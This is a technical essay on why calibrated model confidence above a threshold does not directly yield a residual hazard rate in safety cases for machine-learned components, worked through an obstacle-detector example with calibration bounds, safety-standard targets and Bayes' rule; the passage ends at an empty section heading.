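# Deriving residual hazard rates from calibrated model confidence in safety arguments

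## The argument from a confidence threshold to a hazard rate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer writes it, and an independent person or organization, called the assessor, judges whether it holds. Much of that judgment depends on the residual hazard rate, which is how often a dangerous state still occurs, per hour, flight or other unit of exposure, after all safety measures have acted.

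This rate is hard to determine for components trained by machine learning, because nobody writes down the rule that a neural network follows and so nobody can inspect it for faults. Most such components do, however, produce a number that looks relevant. A classifier typically attaches a model confidence, between 0 and 1, to each prediction, which suggests a simple argument for a hazard rate. If the system acts only on predictions with high confidence, and the confidence has been checked for accuracy, then dangerous errors cannot occur more often than some stated rate. One step of this argument is sound probability theory, but the others rest on unstated premises.

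### A detector, a threshold and a fallback

As an example, a vehicle has an obstacle detector that labels each camera image "clear" or "obstacle" and outputs a model confidence with the label. The developer chooses a confidence threshold t, say 0.999. When the confidence is at or above t, the prediction is accepted and the vehicle acts on the label, driving on at "clear" and braking at "obstacle". When the confidence is below t, the vehicle disregards the label and slows down. Slowing down is the fallback, the system's behavior whenever it does not accept a prediction. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) lists other fallbacks, namely switching to a less effective but safety-proven algorithm, asking the driver to take over, and performing a minimal-risk maneuver.

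The hazard in this example is the vehicle driving on while an obstacle is in its path. Some engineers use the word more broadly. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university compendium, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as the rotating drum of a washing machine, and calls the door opening mid-cycle a hazardous event. The narrower sense is more useful for an argument about rates because one can count how often per hour a vehicle enters a given state.

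Coverage, written c, is the share of all predictions that the system accepts. Suppose the detector processes a million images, 900,000 of its predictions reach the threshold t, and 450 of those are wrong. Coverage is then 0.9. The accepted error rate, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, is 450 in 900,000, or 0.0005. The remaining error rate, the share of all images on which the prediction is both accepted and wrong, is coverage times the accepted error rate, or 0.00045. A developer can always lower the remaining error rate by raising t, but the system then accepts fewer predictions and the vehicle slows down more often. The same trade-off applies outside driving. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a filter for harmful videos in which a fast model keeps the cases above a threshold and passes the rest to a slower one. Its developers chose the threshold by measuring coverage, and accuracy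 on the retained cases, at a range of settings.

The argument also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that among predictions given confidence v, a fraction v are correct. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) illustrates this with a program that reads eye scans. Of the images to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should show disease. Similarly, of all the images that the obstacle detector labels with confidence 0.999, whichever label it gives, 999 in a thousand should be labeled correctly. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions and guarantees nothing about any single image.

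Rudner and Toner point out that training optimizes for accurate outputs, not calibrated probabilities, so there is no particular reason to think that an output with a raw score of 99.9% is more likely to be right than one with a score of 95%. The scores must also sum to one across the available labels. A detector with mud on its lens must still split that total between "clear" and "obstacle", because it has no label for "neither of these". Developers therefore usually adjust the scores after training and check the result against labeled data.

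### Three meanings of "confidence"

Model confidence is the score on one prediction, whereas a statistical confidence level is the certainty attached to a bound computed from test data. Kläs and colleagues distinguish the two in an example about a component that recognizes stop signs. They require the probability that the component overlooks a stop sign without issuing a warning to stay below 0.002, and they require a confidence level of 99.99% for the statistics that show the component meets this target. A developer can raise the confidence level by collecting more test images, without improving the component.

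An assessor's confidence in the argument as a whole is another kind of confidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments for Dstl, the British defense ministry's science laboratory. They divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that link them, and ask the assessor to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not be supported, such as a hazard the developer overlooked, a test that covered too little, or a personal bias. The assessor's confidence can reflect statistical uncertainty, but also the possibility that an assumption is false, which no test statistic measures. Bloomfield and colleagues call the numerical combination of such doubts a research topic and write that in many situations the result will be a verbal judgment such as "adequate". They cover the confidence measures of machine-learned models in a separate appendix.

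Suppose a safety case states: "The obstacle detector operates at 99.9% confidence, so it misses at most one obstacle in a thousand." If 99.9% is the threshold, the inference requires calibration, and even then calibration describes wrong predictions in general, not missed obstacles. If 99.9% is a confidence level, the sentence omits the bound it applies to. One hundred independent accepted predictions without an error would justify, at a confidence level of 99.9%, only the claim that fewer than about 7% of accepted predictions are wrong. If 99.9% expresses how sure someone is of the safety case, it doesn't measure how many obstacles the detector misses. A clearer version would state the threshold, the test result and the assessor's judgment separately: "The vehicle acts only on predictions with a model confidence of at least 0.999. Tests show, at a confidence level of 95%, that at most one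 obstacle in a thousand goes undetected without triggering the fallback. The assessor finds the test adequate for summer but doubts the winter data."

### Why developers want the argument

Perception errors will not go away. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) examine automated emergency braking, which is closely related to the obstacle detector, and trace the uncertainty to several sources. Lens flare distorts camera images, and manhole covers produce spurious radar echoes. The training data may not represent real road conditions, and the trained network may respond unpredictably to small changes in its input. Rueß and Burton propose adding confidence levels for each object's position and motion to the vehicle's internal model of its surroundings, so a developer who uses model confidence has some precedent for doing so.

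Traditional software has no numerical failure target of its own because it fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same state always gives the same output. Kläs and colleagues note that safety standards instead set a target for the whole safety function, including its software. Developers usually find and remove faults in ordinary software during development. Kläs and colleagues consider this insufficient for a learned component, since faults are likely to remain. They propose deriving a numerical target for the component from the function's target, which then requires evidence that the component meets it.

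Counting rare failures directly takes a great deal of test data. A threshold t on a calibrated score seems to bound the failure rate with almost no effort, since setting t to 0.999 appears to limit failures to one in a thousand. It also seems to let the developer meet a stricter target just by raising t and having passengers wait longer.

### The five premises

In its strongest form the argument assumes a careful developer. This developer calibrated the scores on images that played no part in training, checked them on yet another set, fixed the threshold before looking at the results, and wrote down the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive. The argument then runs:

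1. The model's confidence is calibrated.
2. The resulting bound covers the hazardous errors, those in which the detector outputs "clear" with an obstacle present.
3. The test data suffice to establish this.
4. Operation resembles the test.
5. The error per decision converts into a rate per hour, and the fallback is safe.

Conclusion: the vehicle drives on with an obstacle in its path no more than a stated number of times per hour.

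The naive version of the argument stops much earlier, at the conclusion that with t = 0.999, at most one accepted prediction in a thousand is wrong. As a statement about long-run averages, this follows from exact calibration, because every accepted prediction belongs to a group in which at least 999 in a thousand are right. Calibration also answers part of a common objection. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of safeguards for robots and vehicles, argues that a model's confidence is a property of its internal computation, and that a model can be confident while its representation of the scene is wrong. This is correct for a raw score. Calibration would tie the score to how often the model is right about the world, but only on average over the group, so the model can still be confidently wrong about a particular image.

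At this threshold the argument allows an error rate of 0.001, which even a calibration gap of a few thousandths would exceed. Published gaps are much larger. *SafeLens* reports one of 0.031 for predictions with confidence between 0.9 and 1. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicts the chance that a camera-controlled system will stay safe, and its average bounds on calibration error range from about 0.04 for a simple balancing task to about 0.09 for a racing car. Neither project set out to support a claim of one in a thousand, and a gap can be harmless if the model is right more often than its scores imply. Still, "well calibrated" in the ordinary research sense leaves an uncertainty some thirty to ninety times the error rate to be claimed in the safety case.

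Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the other four premises would still be unproven. The bound on wrong predictions includes both false alarms and missed obstacles. Kläs and colleagues use the term "safety-related failure" only for wrong outputs that can lead to a hazard, which for the stop-sign component means only overlooked signs. The naive conclusion also does not rule out that the one error in a thousand occurs on an image with a pedestrian in it.

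The premise about test data is statistical. The discussion of calibration so far has taken it for granted by referring to true shares, which a developer can only estimate from samples. The premise about operation depends partly on geography and season. Rudner and Toner give the example of a car trained on San Francisco's roads and then deployed in Boston in winter, and they stress that a model calibrated on one kind of data is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on another.

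The argument assumes that the fallback is safe, which depends on the vehicle and the traffic around it, not on calibration. Slowing down is sensible on an empty street but less clearly so in the fast lane of a motorway. Handing over to a person may be impossible. Rueß and Burton observe that emergency braking has to work without human intervention because it requires reaction times well below what people can manage. They add that a wrongly executed emergency stop can itself cause severe harm, so accepting a false "obstacle" output also carries risk.

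The five premises do not average out. A developer with superb calibration and no evidence on winter roads has no bound for winter roads.

### The targets in the standards

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety functions in electrical and programmable systems. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Lundteigen reproduces the failure range for each level. For large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ties the permitted probability of a failure condition to the severity of its effects.

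| Class | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Aviation, minor | order of 10⁻³ or less | |
| Aviation, major | order of 10⁻⁵ or less | |
| Aviation, hazardous | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | |
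| Aviation, catastrophic | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | |

The aviation figures are averages per flight hour, and "catastrophic" means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the smallest figure, 10⁻⁹, comes from an objective of less than one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) for all of an aircraft's systems together. That objective is divided among roughly a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

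The per-demand figures in the right-hand column of the table apply to functions that face less than one demand a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. Kläs and colleagues count collision avoidance among the continuous functions, for which the standard sets a failure rate per hour, and an obstacle detector on a moving vehicle is also a continuous function. One in a thousand is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the right-hand column, but that column can't be used to rate the detector.

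Meeting the numerical target would not be enough by itself. The FAA describes its probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgment, and it separately requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions, as Lundteigen notes. But the draft third edition covers one class of AI software directly and a second class only in combination with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* page. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Part 2 of the new edition had reached the final-text stage at the IEC by the end of May 2026, while part 3 of the companion specification, which contains the worked examples, was still an ISO/IEC committee draft in April.

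The hourly figures can at least be used for comparison. Suppose the obstacle detector makes one decision per second, which is slow for a camera, and the vehicle accepts nearly all of them. That is 3,600 decisions an hour, so an error rate of one in a thousand among accepted decisions allows up to 3.6 errors an hour. The upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level, is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A rate of 3.6 an hour is 360,000 times that limit and 360 million times the limit for SIL 4.

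The comparison is harsh because it treats every wrong prediction as a hazard. Many of the errors will be false alarms, the next image may correct a miss, and radar may detect what the camera did not. Kläs and colleagues also say that measures elsewhere in the system commonly reduce the probability of a hazard further. But these measures would have to reduce it by a factor of 360,000, which is a large reduction, and calibration provides no evidence that they do.

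## What calibration implies about errors above the threshold

With perfect calibration, the naive argument's bound of 1 − t holds. Imperfect calibration gives a weaker bound, which is usually useless at a strict threshold. Both bounds apply to the true long-run shares of right and wrong predictions and don't account for error in a developer's estimates of those shares.

### If calibration is perfect

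Under perfect calibration, a share 1 − v of the group of predictions with confidence v is wrong. The accepted predictions consist of many such groups, one for each value of v between t and 1. Averaging over the groups, with each group weighted by its size, gives:

accepted error rate = average of (1 − v) over the accepted predictions

Every accepted prediction has a confidence of at least t, so each term in this average is at most 1 − t. The accepted error rate is therefore also at most 1 − t. Multiplying it by coverage c gives the remaining error rate, which is at most (1 − t)c.

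The true rate will normally be lower than the bound. If half of the accepted predictions have confidence 0.999 and the other half 0.9999, the accepted error rate is 0.00055. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) studies a gate that decides whether a simple model may replace an expensive one. It states that a perfectly calibrated gate has a violation rate equal to 1 − t, but this is true only if every accepted prediction has confidence exactly equal to the threshold.

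A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still not be useful. Suppose a detector is right on 97% of images and reports a confidence of 0.97 on every one of them, which makes it perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.999, the vehicle rejects every prediction and always crawls, and with a threshold of 0.95, it accepts every prediction, including all the errors. The detector cannot rank its right predictions above its wrong ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) treats detecting failures and calibrating confidence as related but independent tasks.

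### If calibration is off by a little

Now let a(v) be the true share of right predictions among those with confidence v. The calibration error, ε, is the average distance between v and a(v) over all predictions, accepted or not. In the group with confidence v, the share of wrong predictions is 1 − a(v), which splits into two parts:

1 − a(v) = (1 − v) + (v − a(v))

The first part is the error rate implied by the model's confidence. The second is the amount by which the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, which is negative where the model is underconfident.

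Adding up both parts over the accepted predictions, as a share of all predictions, gives the remaining error rate. The first part contributes at most (1 − t)c, as before. The second contributes at most ε, because ε already counts the full gap on every prediction, and the accepted predictions cannot account for more than the total. So:

remaining error rate ≤ (1 − t)c + ε

Dividing by coverage gives the bound for accepted predictions:

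accepted error rate ≤ 1 − t + ε/c

Suppose the obstacle detector has a threshold of 0.999, a coverage of 0.8 and a calibration error ε of 0.01. The bound on the accepted error rate is 0.001 + 0.01/0.8, or 0.0135, which is 13.5 times the 0.001 from the naive argument. Almost all of the bound comes from the calibration error. The table shows how the bound changes with ε for this threshold and a looser one, with coverage held at 0.8.

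| Calibration error ε | Bound at t = 0.999 | Multiple of 1 − t | Bound at t = 0.9 | Multiple of 1 − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 1.1 | 0.1001 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0023 | 2.3 | 0.1013 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0135 | 13.5 | 0.1125 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0635 | 63.5 | 0.1625 | 1.6 |

The effect of a calibration error ε on the bound depends on its size relative to 1 − t, where t is the confidence threshold. An error of 0.01, which would be a good result in a research paper, loosens the bound only slightly at a threshold of 0.9 but makes it useless at 0.999, where the error is ten times 1 − t. To keep the bound within 10% of the claimed 0.001, a developer needs a calibration error below 0.00008.

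Raising the threshold can loosen the bound on the accepted error rate, because 1 − t shrinks but ε/c grows as coverage falls. If moving t from 0.999 to 0.9999 cuts coverage from 0.8 to 0.5, the bound rises from 0.0135 to 0.0201. The bound on the remaining error rate improves slightly, but it can never fall below ε. When calibration is imperfect, a developer therefore can't rely on meeting a stricter target just by raising t. The true error rate may well fall as t rises, even though the guarantee derived from calibration stops improving.

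Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove a closely related result using a sharper measure, the cutoff calibration error. Each range of confidence values has a score, which is the sum of the signed gaps between confidence and outcome for the predictions in that range, divided by the number of all predictions. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute score over all ranges. If it is at most δ, the average gap within any range is at most δ divided by the share of predictions in that range. For the range from t to 1 that share is c, so the accepted error rate is at most 1 − t + δ/c. Since δ never exceeds ε, this bound is at least as tight. Letting positive and negative gaps cancel is valid here because the accepted error rate is itself an average.

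Some other measures of calibration support no such bound. Rossellini and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to the detector. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.74 to three quarters of the images and is always right on them, and assigns 0.76 to the remaining quarter and is always wrong. Changing every score by 0.01, to 0.75, would make the detector perfectly calibrated, so it is nearly perfect by a measure called distance from calibration. But a threshold of 0.75 accepts all the wrong predictions and none of the correct ones. The ordinary calibration error is 0.385, which is large enough to reveal the problem.

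### Why the average says little about the top of the scale

The bound assumes the worst case, in which all of the calibration error sits above the threshold, and a developer might object to this. But consider two detectors, both with coverage 0.8 and calibration error 0.01. The first is perfectly calibrated on accepted predictions and off by 0.05 on the rest. The second is perfectly calibrated on the rest and overstates its confidence by 0.0125 on accepted predictions. The first detector's error rate on accepted predictions stays within the claimed bound of 0.001, while the second's may be up to 13.5 times that bound. Both patterns are plausible, and the calibration error cannot be used to distinguish them because it is the same for both. Even if the error were spread evenly over all predictions, the bound would be 0.011, which is 11 times the claim.

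The direction of the error also matters, because only overconfidence can break the bound. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error of a two-class model into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which add up to the total, and shows that the two can be estimated separately. The overconfident part can therefore replace ε in the formula. If a model is consistently underconfident, the bound of 1 − t holds however large its calibration error.

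A low calibration error can also come about for reasons that have nothing to do with trustworthy scores:

- Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 language models on scientific questions, collecting 685,000 responses. They warn that when a model's confidences collapse into one narrow range, and that range happens to match its average accuracy, ECE (the usual estimate of calibration error) can be "deceptively low" although no threshold on the scores does anything useful.
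- *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a case of this kind. On clean images a small model was 99% accurate, and two different confidence signals both looked well calibrated. One was the confidence the model stated in words and the other came from its internal probabilities. The internal signal ranked a right answer above a wrong one 92% of the time. The stated confidence did so 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss.
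- *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) describes classifiers with many classes and little training data that achieve a low ECE through blanket underconfidence.

The remedy is to measure calibration only on the predictions the system acts on. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) defines a model as selectively calibrated if, among accepted predictions given confidence v, a fraction v is correct. The selective calibration error, ε_acc, is the average gap between v and that fraction over accepted predictions. The derivation above then gives an error rate among accepted predictions of at most 1 − t + ε_acc, with no division by coverage and no contribution from predictions the vehicle ignores.

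Above a confidence threshold of 0.999, a model can't be underconfident by more than 0.001, because no group of predictions is right more than 100% of the time. Any larger gap must be overconfidence. If the selective calibration error ε_acc is 0.01, for example, the accepted error rate must lie between 0.009 and 0.011, so the two are nearly equal. A developer who knows ε_acc precisely enough to use it in a safety case has in effect measured the error rate directly, and calibration adds very little.

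An alternative measure, the maximum calibration error, is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence value. If it is at most m, the accepted error rate is at most 1 − t + m at every threshold t, including strict ones. *Socrates Loss* (2026) recommends this measure in principle for high-stakes uses but leaves it out of its own results because a few sparsely filled bins can dominate it. This is a serious problem when estimating the gap from data, since the bins near a strict threshold contain few errors almost by definition.

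Selective calibration still averages over different kinds of images. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that, at the same confidence value, a model may be overconfident on one type of input and underconfident on another, and that these types need not match any category a person would think of. The bound still holds as long as the mix of inputs stays the same, because the accepted error rate also averages over these types.

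Fisch and colleagues try to exploit such differences. They leave the original model unchanged and train a small second model to reject inputs on which the first model's confidence is unreliable. In their toy example, the confidence is exact for one type of input and too low by a fixed amount for another, so accepting only the first type brings the selective calibration error to zero. The obstacle detector could reject images taken through a wet lens, if wet lenses spoiled its calibration. On image recognition and lung cancer prediction, the method reduced calibration error by 18–25% compared with typical alternatives such as rejecting low-confidence inputs. But reducing a calibration error of 0.01 to the 0.00008 computed above would take a cut of over 99%.

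### Confident errors in current models

Few researchers report the error rate above a threshold alongside the average calibration error. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports both for guard models, which check whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response, is unsafe. Like the obstacle detector, a guard model chooses between two labels and attaches a confidence to its choice.

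Most guard models read the text and then predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues suspected that this encourages overconfidence and shortcuts, such as reacting to one alarming phrase. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once with the text labeled "safe" and once with it labeled "unsafe". It picks the label that makes the text easier to reconstruct, and the size of the difference determines its confidence.

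The evaluation compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 existing guard models on seven datasets outside its training data. Three datasets consisted of requests, three of responses, and one of harmless requests with alarming wording. The evaluation measured ECE and negative log-likelihood (NLL), which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A wrong verdict scores 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and 6.9 at 0.999. The table gives the averages for seven of the 13 models, and lower is better in both columns.

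| Guard model | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.258 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of all 13 models. Even so, with a threshold of 0.999, the formula gives a bound of at least 0.088 on its accepted error rate, about 88 times the claimed rate of 0.001. LLaDA-Guard's ECE also varies widely, from 0.019 on one collection of responses to 0.160 on one collection of requests.

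ECE can be a poor measure of confident errors. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have practically equal ECEs, but Llama Guard 4's NLL is more than three times as high. Lower accuracy could explain some of this difference, but the two models' Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.127 and 0.104. The Brier score averages the squared gap between probability and outcome, which, unlike NLL, limits the penalty for any single mistake. The most likely explanation is that Llama Guard 4 gives extreme confidence to some of its wrong verdicts, and these are the errors that pass a strict threshold.

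Lek and colleagues also measured these errors more directly with an "overconfident error rate", the share of all examples that a model misclassifies with a confidence above 90%. This is the remaining error rate at a threshold of 0.9. In their plot of this rate against ECE, LLaDA-Guard has low values of both, and Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, has substantially higher values of both. The two measures are related across the models, but ECE alone does not determine the overconfident error rate. In a separate test with harmless requests that contain suspicious trigger words, WildGuard flagged one of the requests with two such words as unsafe at a confidence of 99.4%, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the requests.

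A second kind of confidence is the number a general-purpose language model gives when asked how confident it is. The reliability of that number depends on the model and the task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 understated its confidence on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25%, the level of guessing, or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on two of the four types.

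Newer models differ in the same way. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and counted how often they named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80%. This remaining error rate, now at a threshold of 0.8, was 0.3% of all answers for Claude Fable 5.2, 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, just over 3% for two versions of Gemini 4, and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Claude models were underconfident overall, while DeepSeek's stated confidence averaged 43% and its accuracy was 5%.

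*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a small test of reading charts from images, with 102 questions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean stated confidence was 97.9%, close to its accuracy of 97.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean stated confidence was nearly the same, at 97.8%, but its accuracy was only 84.3%. An operator who saw only the stated confidences could not have told which model to trust. Calibration error is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so Gemini's was at least 0.135 on this test.

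*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports far more errors above a threshold than calibration would allow. In the study, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, which amounts to accepting predictions at t = 0.5. A perfectly calibrated model would fail on at most half of them, and on about 38% given the average stated chance of 61.7%. ChatGPT failed on about 90%. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between the stated and actual success rates, so practically all of the miscalibration was overconfidence. Open research problems are an extreme case, very different from tasks with many past examples to calibrate on.

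None of these experiments tested a threshold near 0.999, and few involved vision, so they do not show how a good obstacle detector would perform. Still, they make it hard to assume that calibration errors are small by default or harmless at the highest confidence levels.

### What recalibration can repair

The best-known method for adjusting an overconfident model's scores is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) gives the two-class version, which converts a confidence p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a temperature T, and converts the result back into a confidence. A temperature above 1 pulls confidences toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a set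 of labeled examples.

Temperature scaling can remove much of a model's overconfidence. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six openly available language models on about 1,400 examples of harmful and harmless content. All six were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. That may well be enough for a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, but it isn't enough for 0.999, where the claimed error rate would be 0.001. Even the smallest initial ECE divided by the largest factor leaves about 0.02, which is 20 times that rate.

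Scaling with these temperatures can greatly reduce a raw score of 0.999. A temperature of 2.7 lowers it to 0.93, and a temperature of 9 lowers it to 0.68. For a prediction to reach 0.999 after scaling with T = 2.7, its raw confidence would have to be within about a hundred-millionth of 1. If the developer of the obstacle detector recalibrates it without changing the threshold, the vehicle may suddenly slow down for most images. This drop in coverage would be correct, since the earlier coverage depended on inflated scores.

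With two labels, temperature scaling never changes the predicted label or the order of predictions by confidence, whatever the value of T. The most confident half contains the same predictions, and so the same errors, before and after scaling. Recalibrating with a fixed threshold therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold on the raw scores. Recalibration gives the developer a better idea of what the threshold means, but it doesn't change the available combinations of coverage and error rate.

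In Hu's results, a model with lower ECE made more errors among its most confident answers. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 0.127, but 24.7% of its answers were still wrong when Hu kept only the most confident half. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE of 0.168, but only 8.4% of its most confident half were wrong. Temperature scaling changes neither error rate. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found the same on a different task, judging whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures improved the calibration of one overconfident model but did not correct its wrong judgments, and they barely changed how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones.

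Using a single temperature also assumes that the model is miscalibrated in the same way everywhere. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested this on Laya, a model that chooses between listed options, by fitting a separate temperature for each of several groups of decisions. One group needed its confidence lowered considerably, while another needed it raised because the existing temperature had made the model underconfident. A shared temperature would leave the first group overconfident and the second underconfident, and the errors above the threshold would tend to come from the first. Fitting one temperature per group corrects this, provided the developer knows what the groups are. Unlike a single temperature, it can also change the order of predictions between groups.

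More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rossellini and colleagues examine Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling that fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. They construct a case in which it stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no curve of that shape fits the truth. They also prove that the cutoff calibration error of isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, shrinks toward zero as the calibration data grow. This is a better guarantee for a safety case. But isotonic regression assigns a confidence of exactly 1 to the highest-scoring predictions if the calibration data contain no errors among them. The detector would then pass any threshold on those images, and how well the data support that confidence depends on how many images there were.

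## Hazardous errors compared with errors in general

Suppose that 0.5% of the scenes a vehicle meets contain an obstacle, and that its detector outputs "clear" with a confidence of 0.995 on every image. Like the earlier detector that reported 0.97 on every image, this one is perfectly calibrated, because "clear" is right in 99.5% of scenes. The detector misses every obstacle, yet all of its outputs pass a threshold of 0.99, and 0.5% of them are wrong, which is within the 1% that the threshold allows.

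Bloomfield and colleagues similarly note that if a phenomenon occurs in 1% of cases, a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. Comparing detectors by calibration error can even favor a useless detector. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under all previously known measures, always predicting the overall frequency gets a calibration error on test data at least as low as reporting the true probabilities.

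A threshold of 0.999 would reject this detector's outputs. But if only 0.05% of scenes contained an obstacle, the constant detector would report 0.9995 and pass again. As obstacles become rarer, a detector can pass stricter thresholds without using the image.

### The chance of an error and the chance of a miss

Calibration limits how often an obstacle is present when the detector outputs an accepted "clear". A passenger would rather know how often the detector outputs an accepted "clear" when an obstacle is present. For the constant detector these probabilities are 0.5% and 100%. Bayes' rule connects them:

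P(accepted "clear" | obstacle) = P(obstacle | accepted "clear") × P(accepted "clear") / P(obstacle)

A better detector, with a threshold of 0.999, might output an accepted "clear" in 900,000 of a million scenes. If one in a thousand of these outputs is wrong, 900 of them are missed obstacles. If 0.5% of scenes contain an obstacle, there are 5,000 obstacles, and the detector misses 18% of them. A safety case that used the threshold to claim that the detector "misses at most one obstacle in a thousand" would understate the miss rate by a factor of 180. For that claim to be true, no more than five of the 900,000 outputs could be wrong, which would require a threshold of about 0.9999944.

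The table keeps the 900 wrong outputs fixed and changes only how common obstacles are.

| Scenes with an obstacle | Obstacles per million scenes | Share of obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.09% | 900 | 100% |

Below the last row, the calibration bound on misses is higher than the number of obstacles. The bound still holds, but the rarity of obstacles already sets a tighter limit.

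A hazard analysis needs the probability of a miss given an obstacle and the frequency of obstacles. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, define the hazard for a driverless freight train as the detection system signaling "no obstacle" when one is present. They multiply the frequency of obstacles or degraded camera data, which they put at two a day, by the probability that the system fails to respond to such an event. Suppose both daily events are obstacles, each stays in view for ten seconds, and the detector makes one decision per second. Obstacles are then present in 20 of 86,400 daily decisions. A detector that always reports "clear" with a confidence of 0.99977 would be perfectly calibrated and pass a threshold of 0.999, but it would produce a hazard every twelve hours, while the tolerable rate adopted in the paper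 is one in ten million hours.

The conversion works in both directions if the developer knows how often obstacles occur and in what share of scenes a "clear" is accepted. Both figures must come from the same mix of scenes as the error rate. Test sets often contain far more obstacles than ordinary roads, and the mix can change again in operation.

Perfect calibration also links false alarms to misses. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) defines a classifier's error as the probability it assigns to the wrong answer, and proves that the ratio between a calibrated classifier's average errors on the two classes depends only on how common each class is. If 0.5% of scenes contain an obstacle, the average error on those scenes is 199 times the average error on clear ones. A calibrated detector that assigns an average probability of 0.001 to an obstacle when the road is clear therefore assigns an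 average probability of 0.199 to "clear" when an obstacle is there.

### Calibration per class and per subgroup

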